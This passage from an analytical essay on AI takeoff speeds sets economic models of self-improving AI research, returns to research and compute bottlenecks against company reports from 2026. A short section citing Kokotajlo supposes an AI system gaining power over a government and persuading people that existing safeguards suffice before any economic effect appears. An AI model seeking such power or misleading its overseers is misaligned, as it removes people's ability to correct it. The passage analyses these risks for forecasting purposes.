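| Return to research | 1 | research effort that grows 1 percent a year sustains 1 percent yearly growth in efficiency |
| Effect of capability on research | 0.09 | one more index point adds about 9 percent to research effort |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | 6.5 | 1 percent more efficiency adds 0.065 index points |

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient in a year, capability rises by 0.065 points, which adds about 0.59 percent to research effort. Research effort that grows by 0.59 percent a year can sustain only 0.59 percent yearly growth in efficiency, so progress slows unless additional people or chips make up the difference.

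The return to research is 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from comparing the index scores of many AI systems with the computing power used to train them. The 0.09 comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point.

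With the other two terms fixed, the middle one would have to reach 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

This threshold is easy to confuse with the threshold of 1 for Yudkowsky's reinvestment factor k. When k is above 1, improvement sustains itself, but it may grow only at a steady exponential rate, as the neutrons did in Fermi's reactor. In the economists' condition, a product of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, and growth speeds up only if the product is higher. A product below 1 slows progress but doesn't stop it. If doubling research effort makes efficiency rise twice as fast, then with a product of 0.59 and no growth in staff or chips, each doubling of efficiency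 would take about a third longer than the last. Without any help from AI, each would take twice as long as the last.

A loop below the threshold can also speed up progress while staff and chips are still growing, even though it never becomes self-sustaining. If they grow at a steady rate, a product of 0.59 eventually makes algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without the loop, because 1 + 0.59 + 0.59² + … adds up to about 2.4.

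### The weakest numbers

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how AI capability affects research. They consider Anthropic's fourfold figure very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's own work. Research needs computing power too, so even a true fourfold gain for staff would raise total research effort less than fourfold. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

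| Gain in research effort over 16 index points | Gain per point | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 (0.59 with the rounded 9%) |
| 12 times | 17% | 1.0 |

The last column uses logarithmic growth rates, so a 17 percent gain counts as about 0.155, which is roughly the threshold. The reported gains suggest that the loop probably hasn't crossed it, but they average the effect over 16 points, and the effect has probably been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 percent, and the product would now be about 1.1. So even if the average overstates the effect for the whole period, it could understate it for the most recent models.

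The return to research is uncertain too. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With research effort tripling each year, these estimates imply a return of about 0.4 to 2.1 and a product of about 0.2 to 1.2. Research effort may also have started to grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than algorithms are improving, the return is below 1.

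Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best measured of the three numbers, but it assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training older designs with and without particular inventions. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that they explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Inventions that help more at larger scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for the rest, or a gain of 9 percent a year.

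As an extreme example, suppose capability equals training power multiplied by the lower of algorithmic quality and training power. Once algorithmic quality exceeds training power, further algorithmic improvements add nothing until developers use more chips. The past record would then greatly overstate what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips. This is a serious problem for any forecast of self-sustaining acceleration, because almost all the evidence comes from years when computing power was growing rapidly.

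The loop could also cross the threshold only briefly. Suppose training involves two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that step to nothing, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI will almost certainly be better at improving some parts of the process than others. They also think the acceleration might stay within tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Algorithms would then improve ever faster, with much less effect on the rest of the economy.

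### When AI does nearly all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more favourable answer in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), mainly because they assumed a later stage, in which AI already does all AI research. Doubling the efficiency of the AI systems then doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run, so the last two terms of the condition no longer slow the loop. Acceleration requires only that the return to research exceed 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that return at between 1 and 4, which would mean acceleration across nearly all of their range.

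Tadepalli lists the main published estimates of this return.

| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Image recognition, one study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Image recognition, another study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several areas of AI, Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

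On the same measure, chip density had a return of about 5 between 1971 and 2014, meaning it grew about five times as fast as the research behind it. Ideas therefore seem to be getting harder to find more quickly in AI software than they did in chip design, which supports Thorstad's general point. But most of the central estimates are still above 1, the level above which fully automated research would accelerate.

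Tadepalli thinks it is a mistake to count researchers without considering their ability. If enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore models AI's capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all) separately from its efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power).

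Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, AI would finish its own tasks almost instantly and then sit idle until people finished the rest. Improving capability alone would force developers to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, without increasing the total amount of machine work.

The return to research is closer to the threshold for efficiency than for capability. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers rises about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale, 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and the lengths of its test tasks. He infers that each doubling in the length AI can manage automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. After he removes the part of this progress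 that came from more chips, the return is 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only represent the spread of published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

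A return just above 1 would also produce a gentle acceleration. Suppose again that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. Once AI did nearly all the research, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 4 percent less time than the last if the return were 1.07, compared with 29 percent less if it were 2.

### Whether experiments need more chips

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a system with it. If experiments are essential, adding millions of AI researchers might achieve little without more chips for experiments.

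*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the problem using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important, and only the number of researchers grows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the researchers | With a million times the researchers | Upper limit |
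|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 89 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | none |

If the elasticity is below 1, there is always a limit, and Whitfill and Wu show that software alone could cause an explosion only if discoveries became easier to make as algorithms improved. They find this implausible because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as the extra researchers outweigh the rising difficulty of new ideas, so the calculation already accounts for Thorstad's objection.

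To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, computing power was probably a good replacement for labour. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck.

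But AI systems also became much larger, so an experiment close to the size of the best current system needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments instead of the raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need raw computing power or experiments close to the size of the best current system.

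The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company's research always used a third as much computing power as its training runs. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of experiments a company could run never changed. That ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used about nine times as much computing power as the final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but its size shows how little outsiders know about computing power for research, the most important input after the researchers.

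Better researchers might also need less computing power for each discovery. If they could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. In the model, a fixed gain in efficiency doesn't affect whether growth explodes, but AI systems that kept getting more efficient could keep easing the bottleneck. Even if the bottleneck remained, with an elasticity of 0.9 research could in principle speed up several hundredfold before reaching the limit.

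### Money as part of the loop

In practice, the supply of chips isn't fixed. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues found that connected loops of this kind can accelerate progress even when no single loop is strong enough to do so by itself, because the loops reinforce one another.

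This could change the conclusion drawn from the 0.59. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the model, the loop through training power adds to that figure 6.5 times the effect of capability on a company's spending. If each index point led a company to spend about 6 percent more on chips, the total would reach 1. That seems a small increase for a company whose revenue triples every year, although investors currently pay for most of the spending.

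However, this route is slower than improving software. A company has to wait for factories and power stations to be built, and if every company wants more chips at once, prices rise. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Adding money to the loop therefore makes acceleration more likely in the long run, but is a weaker reason to expect a takeoff within months.

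### How long each round takes

None of these conditions gives a date, because the product of the three terms and the return to research are both pure numbers, without a unit of time. If each round of improvement doubles an AI system's capability by some measure, ten rounds multiply it about a thousandfold. That takes two and a half years if each round lasts three months, and ten weeks if each lasts a week.

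In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University argues that economists' models have neglected how long each round of self-improvement takes. Growth can become infinite at a fixed date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If they last a year, then half a year, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14.4 years, and infinitely many would never finish.

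A few years of accelerating progress would therefore reveal little about how far it would go. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially but might never approach infinity. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long each round takes, especially for the main stages of training.

### What AI companies report

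The best evidence about the self-improvement loop is almost all self-reported by the companies that run it, and the figures measure different things. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In an Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

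The broadest measure comes from Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). According to Tadepalli, they sorted Anthropic's research on its models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and rated how far Claude had automated it. By this measure, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

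Yet Anthropic also says it has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, similarly reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These reports are consistent with the others. If AI makes half of the research work four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, research overall speeds up only 1.6-fold. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines of code may also be merging less important code.

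Anthropic's measure offers a rough check on Tadepalli's calculation. The share of work that Claude didn't lead fell from more than 99 percent to 74 percent in six months. At that rate it would fall by a little under half in a year, whereas Tadepalli's figures for task lengths imply a fall of about 92 percent. Using the slower rate in his formula lowers the return for capability from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is below the threshold. The measures differ, since Claude may be able to do work that Anthropic doesn't yet let it lead, and six months is a short time. But the comparison is a reason to doubt that capability has passed the threshold as easily as his central estimate suggests.

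OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. AI is clearly doing a growing part of AI research, but neither company has published how much more research gets done for each step up in capability, which is the figure needed to test the economists' condition.

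### Numbers from other fields

Because the companies publish so little, the models still depend on comparisons with whole economies and other kinds of software. Tadepalli needed to know how easily one kind of research task can make up for a shortage of another. He took a value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of economic growth. Research in that field relies partly on how machines and workers replace each other across whole economies, and an AI laboratory may not work the same way. Several estimates of the return to research likewise come from chess programs and image recognition, which may have become harder to improve at a different rate from today's language models.

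Cunningham and colleagues make a similar assumption when they combine people, machine researchers and experiments into a single quantity of research effort. This lets them use the record of human researchers to predict what machine researchers will add. If machines are much better than people at some kinds of discovery and much worse at others, the prediction could be too high or too low.

This is still a better use of analogy than applying the growth rate of farming or industry to AI. Each borrowed number has a specific place in a calculation, so anyone can change it and see what happens. Replacing Tadepalli's 0.61 with zero, which means that no task can make up for another, lowers the return for capability from 3.45 to about 1.35 if his other central values stay the same. Using 0.83, the highest value he considers, raises it to about 8. All three returns are above 1, so his conclusion about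 capability depends much less on the borrowed number than on how quickly AI is taking over research tasks.

AI companies could replace some of these numbers with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI systems as the extra labour would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

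## What AI's record to late 2026 shows about the rival predictions

Nobody can yet check a forecast of takeoff speed directly, but the rival views also imply predictions about the years before a takeoff, and some of those years may already have passed. The table compares the views on four things that outsiders can observe.

| View | Gains in ability | World output before AI surpasses people | Projects in the lead | Adoption |
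|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth modes | gradual, unless machines match people at most jobs at once | could already double within months, since machines need only match people | many | very fast once machines cost less than workers |
| The loop between ideas and population (Kremer, Roodman, Davidson) | no prediction | speeds up as machines replace workers and researchers | no prediction | no prediction |
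| Yudkowsky's fast takeoff | may be abrupt | may hardly change | probably one | no prediction |
| Christiano's continuous takeoff | smooth, though accelerating | doubles within four years before it first doubles within one | many | people use weaker AI widely first |
| AI as a normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | no firm prediction | rises over decades | no prediction | takes decades |

### Ability

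Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such reasoning. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September 2026 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), which is almost exactly on that line.

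The rate of improvement therefore changed once, around the time researchers found a better way to train models, and then stayed steady. Because this index is roughly logarithmic, a straight line on it still means fast improvement.

METR uses a more concrete measure, the length of task an AI system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every four months, or grown about eightfold each year. But the best systems have become too capable for the tests, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were still growing fast but were getting harder to measure.

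The new tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems are probably weaker at judgment because developers train them by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer. But it may take months to learn whether someone chose a good research direction.

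Results from ordinary work are also less impressive than the test scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's trend suggests. The length of task at which OpenAI's AI succeeds 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. Four months is a short period, and Anthropic has not published comparable data.

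The best evidence that progress has sped up again comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. This goes further than Anthropic's earlier statement that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. It also surprised some forecasters, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

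Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Globaia points out that the finding covers one company and is a subjective estimate. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic may also have improved faster partly because it was catching up, since the best public score from any company has stayed close to its old trend.

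In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the public models alone also fit a different explanation, in which Claude Mythos was a single step up and the pace was the same before and after it. The case for a lasting change in pace depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released. If a company normally gains 14 points a year, a one-time bonus of 14 points and a permanent rise to 28 points a year both double the first year's progress, so the two can't be told apart until the following year.

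Even a lasting doubling of the pace would not show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if staff and chips grow steadily, a loop with a product of p eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − p). A doubling needs a p of only 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values between 0.23 and 0.67, all below the threshold of 1 for sustaining acceleration. The true value could be higher, because AI's contribution has grown quickly and the formula applies only once the loop has had time to settle.

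The record so far looks most like Christiano's forecast of smooth but accelerating progress. Machines have mastered coding well before judgment, which also fits Hanson's view that they will overtake human abilities gradually rather than all at once. But the record doesn't favor Christiano's forecast over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky expects the sharpest change only once AI can do AI research largely by itself.

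### World output

The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at a little over 3 percent a year, which is too slow to double the economy in 15 years, the pace Hanson treats as normal for the industrial era. There is therefore no sign yet of a new growth mode, which would first appear as growth clearly above the usual range. Growth is also less than half the 7 percent that, according to Davidson, curves like Roodman's imply for the present.

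In Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, most of the growth in the four-year doubling could come at the end.

| Years of 3 percent growth at the start | Growth needed in each remaining year |
|---|---|
| none | 19% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 83% |

In the last row, growth is ordinary for three years and reaches 83 percent in the fourth, yet the takeoff still counts as slow. So if the first one-year doubling began in January 2030, growth could look normal from 2026 to 2028. Christiano expects a smoother path than this, but ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against his prediction.

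Kokotajlo doubts that economic output is the right thing to watch. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. More capable AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but through different abilities and with different delays, so either could come years before the other. Accelerating the world economy may require new factories, many new products and AI cheap enough to replace workers. Gaining power over a government might take one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Persuading people that existing safeguards were good enough might take even less.

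Kokotajlo offers European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. A large shift of power can therefore happen while output grows at its usual rate. Kokotajlo grants that the comparison is loose, and it can't show what AI would do.

Some current AI systems have abilities that would barely show up in economic output. OpenAI allows only approved security customers to use GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Such a tool could matter a great deal to a government or a criminal.

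Kokotajlo also describes the reverse case, a fast takeoff in which output still grows slowly because the first human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Recent prices suggest that this delay could be short. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task, less than three months after Astra's release. If costs fell that much every three months, an hour of thought that cost $10,000 would cost about $34 nine months later. One drop doesn't establish a trend, and cheap AI would still need time to spread.

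The output figures are evidence against simply extending Roodman's curve from the past. They don't help us choose among the other views, because all of those allow for ordinary growth until AI can replace far more human work than it does now.

### One leading project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single project could pull away from everyone else. Yudkowsky points out that China was growing by about 8 percent a year when he wrote, compared with 3 percent in Australia, because it could easily import what others had learned. Without such imports, the most advanced country should get further and further ahead if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their useful mutations couldn't cross into the other species. Whether a takeoff is local or shared should therefore depend on how easily improvements spread.

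In Yudkowsky's extreme local case, a few secretive projects build systems too different to exchange improvements, and one finds the change that starts runaway self-improvement. The leader may achieve so much in seven days that a rival only that far behind is too late. In the extreme shared case, many similar systems trade improvements, and a company earns more by selling a discovery than by hiding it. Yudkowsky leans towards the local case mainly because he expects very large returns to self-improvement. If some trick produced superintelligence within five seconds, for example, no competitor would happen to find it in the same five seconds. He considers that example too extreme to be plausible. He also concedes that chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their code.

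If AI systems shared their advances with each other, people wouldn't necessarily be included. Yudkowsky compares humans in that case to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. A new way of thinking could spread between machines within minutes, but nobody could install it in a human brain.

Hanson remained unconvinced. In a passage from *The Age of Em* (2016) that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the local scenario "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". He argued that in 60 years of AI research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to how well it worked. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote the Foresight Institute essay on growth modes, reasons that intelligence matters because it makes work more productive, so he doesn't count local improvements as a takeoff unless they noticeably raise world output. That definition excludes the case that worries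 Yudkowsky, in which one project becomes powerful before it has much effect on the economy.

So far the leading AI companies have stayed close together. GPT-4 had the longest run at the top of the capabilities index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points, or about seven weeks of progress at the current pace. OpenAI was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's separate index and took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon passed Google's model too.

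Other developers are further behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Many of the best Chinese models are open, so anyone can download them and, with enough chips, run them. In late 2025 Epoch estimated the average lag of open models from all countries at about three months.

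These leads are small by the standard of Yudkowsky's local case, but the same delay would produce a larger gap if progress were faster. If progress became ten times as fast for everyone and the runner-up stayed seven weeks behind, the gap would grow from two points to about 20, which is the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Companies also withhold their strongest models for a time, so a lead may not show in public scores. Two of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff already hold to some degree. Few companies compete for first place, and at least one of them guards its methods, as Anthropic showed by removing evidence from METR's report.

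Who gains power may depend on which parts of its own development AI speeds up. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if better AI speeds up chip design as well as software, power would be spread among the companies and countries that make chips, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If the feedback loop includes the whole industrial base, China and the Gulf states are more likely to be heavily involved. A software-only loop needs no new factories, so the leading AI company would depend much less on anyone else.

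Hanson's prediction of many competitors has held up better than Yudkowsky's prediction of one, at least while people still direct the research. We can't tell from the figures whether the race would stay close if AI took over that work, because even a short lead could then become large.

### Adoption

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 4 percent said yes in late 2023 and about 9 percent in mid-2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any part of the business. By the new measure, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

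If the share kept rising by six points a year, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031. Electric motors took much longer to supply half the power in American factories. But the AI figure makes adoption look faster than it is, because a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that has reorganised all its work. The electricity figure instead measured how much of the work motors did.

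The revenue of AI companies has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI, so existing customers must be spending far more than before. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it eightfold in a year.

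The acceleration in revenue may come partly from adding companies together. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with 90 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 units and grows tenfold, their combined growth rate rises each year even though neither company's own rate changes.

| Year | First company | Second company | Growth of the total |
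|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 6.6-fold |

The total grows faster every year, although neither company does. Hanson's growth modes combine in the same way. A sector that made up a thousandth of the world economy and kept growing eightfold a year would match the rest of the economy in a little over three years, though nearly all such sectors slow down before then.

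Dangerous or physical work shows the obstacles more clearly. PYMNTS reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. That is impressive for a robot, but one attempt in 25 still fails, and someone has to deal with each failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual adoption fits the share of firms using AI reasonably well. It fits the revenue figures less well, since they suggest that firms that find AI useful quickly start using it more. Neither measure tests Yudkowsky's view, because an AI company could use its own systems for research even if no other firm bought them.

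### Why steady progress doesn't rule out a later jump

Some critics regard the smooth record as a refutation. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that no case of sustained self-improvement had occurred in the 60 years since Good's paper, and that AI progress had been smooth, with no sign of acceleration. He adds that research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

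Neither graph supports so strong a conclusion. El Louadi calculated the smooth line from the growth of computing power rather than from test results, using a formula for how errors fall as computing power rises, so it would be smooth even if the real systems had jumped. We would also expect gains on MMLU to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100 percent.

His claim that people conceived all the major advances he examined is better supported. But if a runaway requires AI to do most of the research, years in which people did most of it are a weak test of the rival predictions. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff gives an 80 percent chance of smooth progress before that stage, and someone who expects a slow one gives 95 percent. An observer who initially considered the two views equally likely should, after seeing smooth progress, still give the fast view a 46 percent chance.

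Yudkowsky also argues that an AI might start a runaway without being as clever as a human computer scientist, if it could try many more changes and build on each success immediately. Researchers keep producing systems that search more intelligently or more extensively than any before them, and none has started a runaway yet. He therefore suggests that the next such system has much less than a 50 percent chance of starting one, but that the chance of some system doing so over the following decades is much higher.

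Laplace's rule of succession, which he mentions, quantifies this. If something has failed to happen n times, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) of happening next time. After 20 systems without a runaway, the chance for the next is 1 in 22, or about 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of the next 20 starts a runaway is 49 percent. These estimates are too high to use as a forecast, because the rule gives the same answer for any event that has failed to happen n times, however absurd. The rule does explain why a record without runaways is stronger evidence about next year than about the next few decades.

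The abilities AI still lacks are another reason for caution. Epoch's EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game, suggests that AI systems struggle to learn from experience. If developers solved that problem, every copy of a system could use what one copy learned, and progress might change pace again, as it did with reasoning models.

More informative evidence would come from conditions that haven't yet occurred.

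| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| AI progress keeps speeding up for years while research staff and computing power stay constant | self-improvement can sustain its own acceleration |
| AI does nearly all AI research for several years, but progress hardly speeds up | a fast takeoff is unlikely without some further change |
| One new model gains 40 index points at once, nearly three years of progress | Christiano was wrong to expect smooth gains |
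| World output grows by 20 percent a year while people still do much of the AI research | Christiano or Hanson was right that economic effects come early |

The second observation would be especially damaging to Yudkowsky's view, because its supporters could no longer explain slow progress by saying that AI hadn't yet taken over the work. Critics and supporters would still have to agree on what counts as "nearly all", because a few remaining human tasks could keep progress slow.

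### How the forecasters judge their own records

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events had supported his view over Hanson's. He said that people who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 were unprepared for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at go, for the language model GPT-3 and for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano answered that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. But he added that it was hard to say who had been surprised unless people stated their predictions in advance.

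Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky replied that they might agree about the near future, since both would extend existing trends until something broke them. Christiano accepted this was possible, but said that Yudkowsky then couldn't later cite five ordinary years as support for his view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one clear disagreement, over whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance. Christiano put it below 4 percent and later raised his figure for a gold medal to 8 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

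Yudkowsky had given the result two to four times the probability that Christiano had, so it favours him by that factor. This is modest evidence from one question, and both men had thought the result unlikely. Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect. Yudkowsky had suggested that a very large rise in world output before the end would favour Christiano. No such rise has occurred, but neither man had predicted one by 2026.

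Hanson has not conceded the argument. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go program by playing against itself, without studying human games. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence that a simple, general method could produce sudden gains. Hanson answered that computer scientists had long built simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that one more such tool was little evidence about AI that could do everything.

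His broader record is mixed. He expected the close race between AI companies, and today's systems get much of their ability from a huge amount of human writing, which fits his view that accumulated knowledge matters more than one brilliant design. But he thought copies of human brains would probably do most human work before other kinds of AI could. By late 2026, engineers were still far from being able to copy a human brain, while AI systems trained on text were already writing much of the code at the companies that built them.
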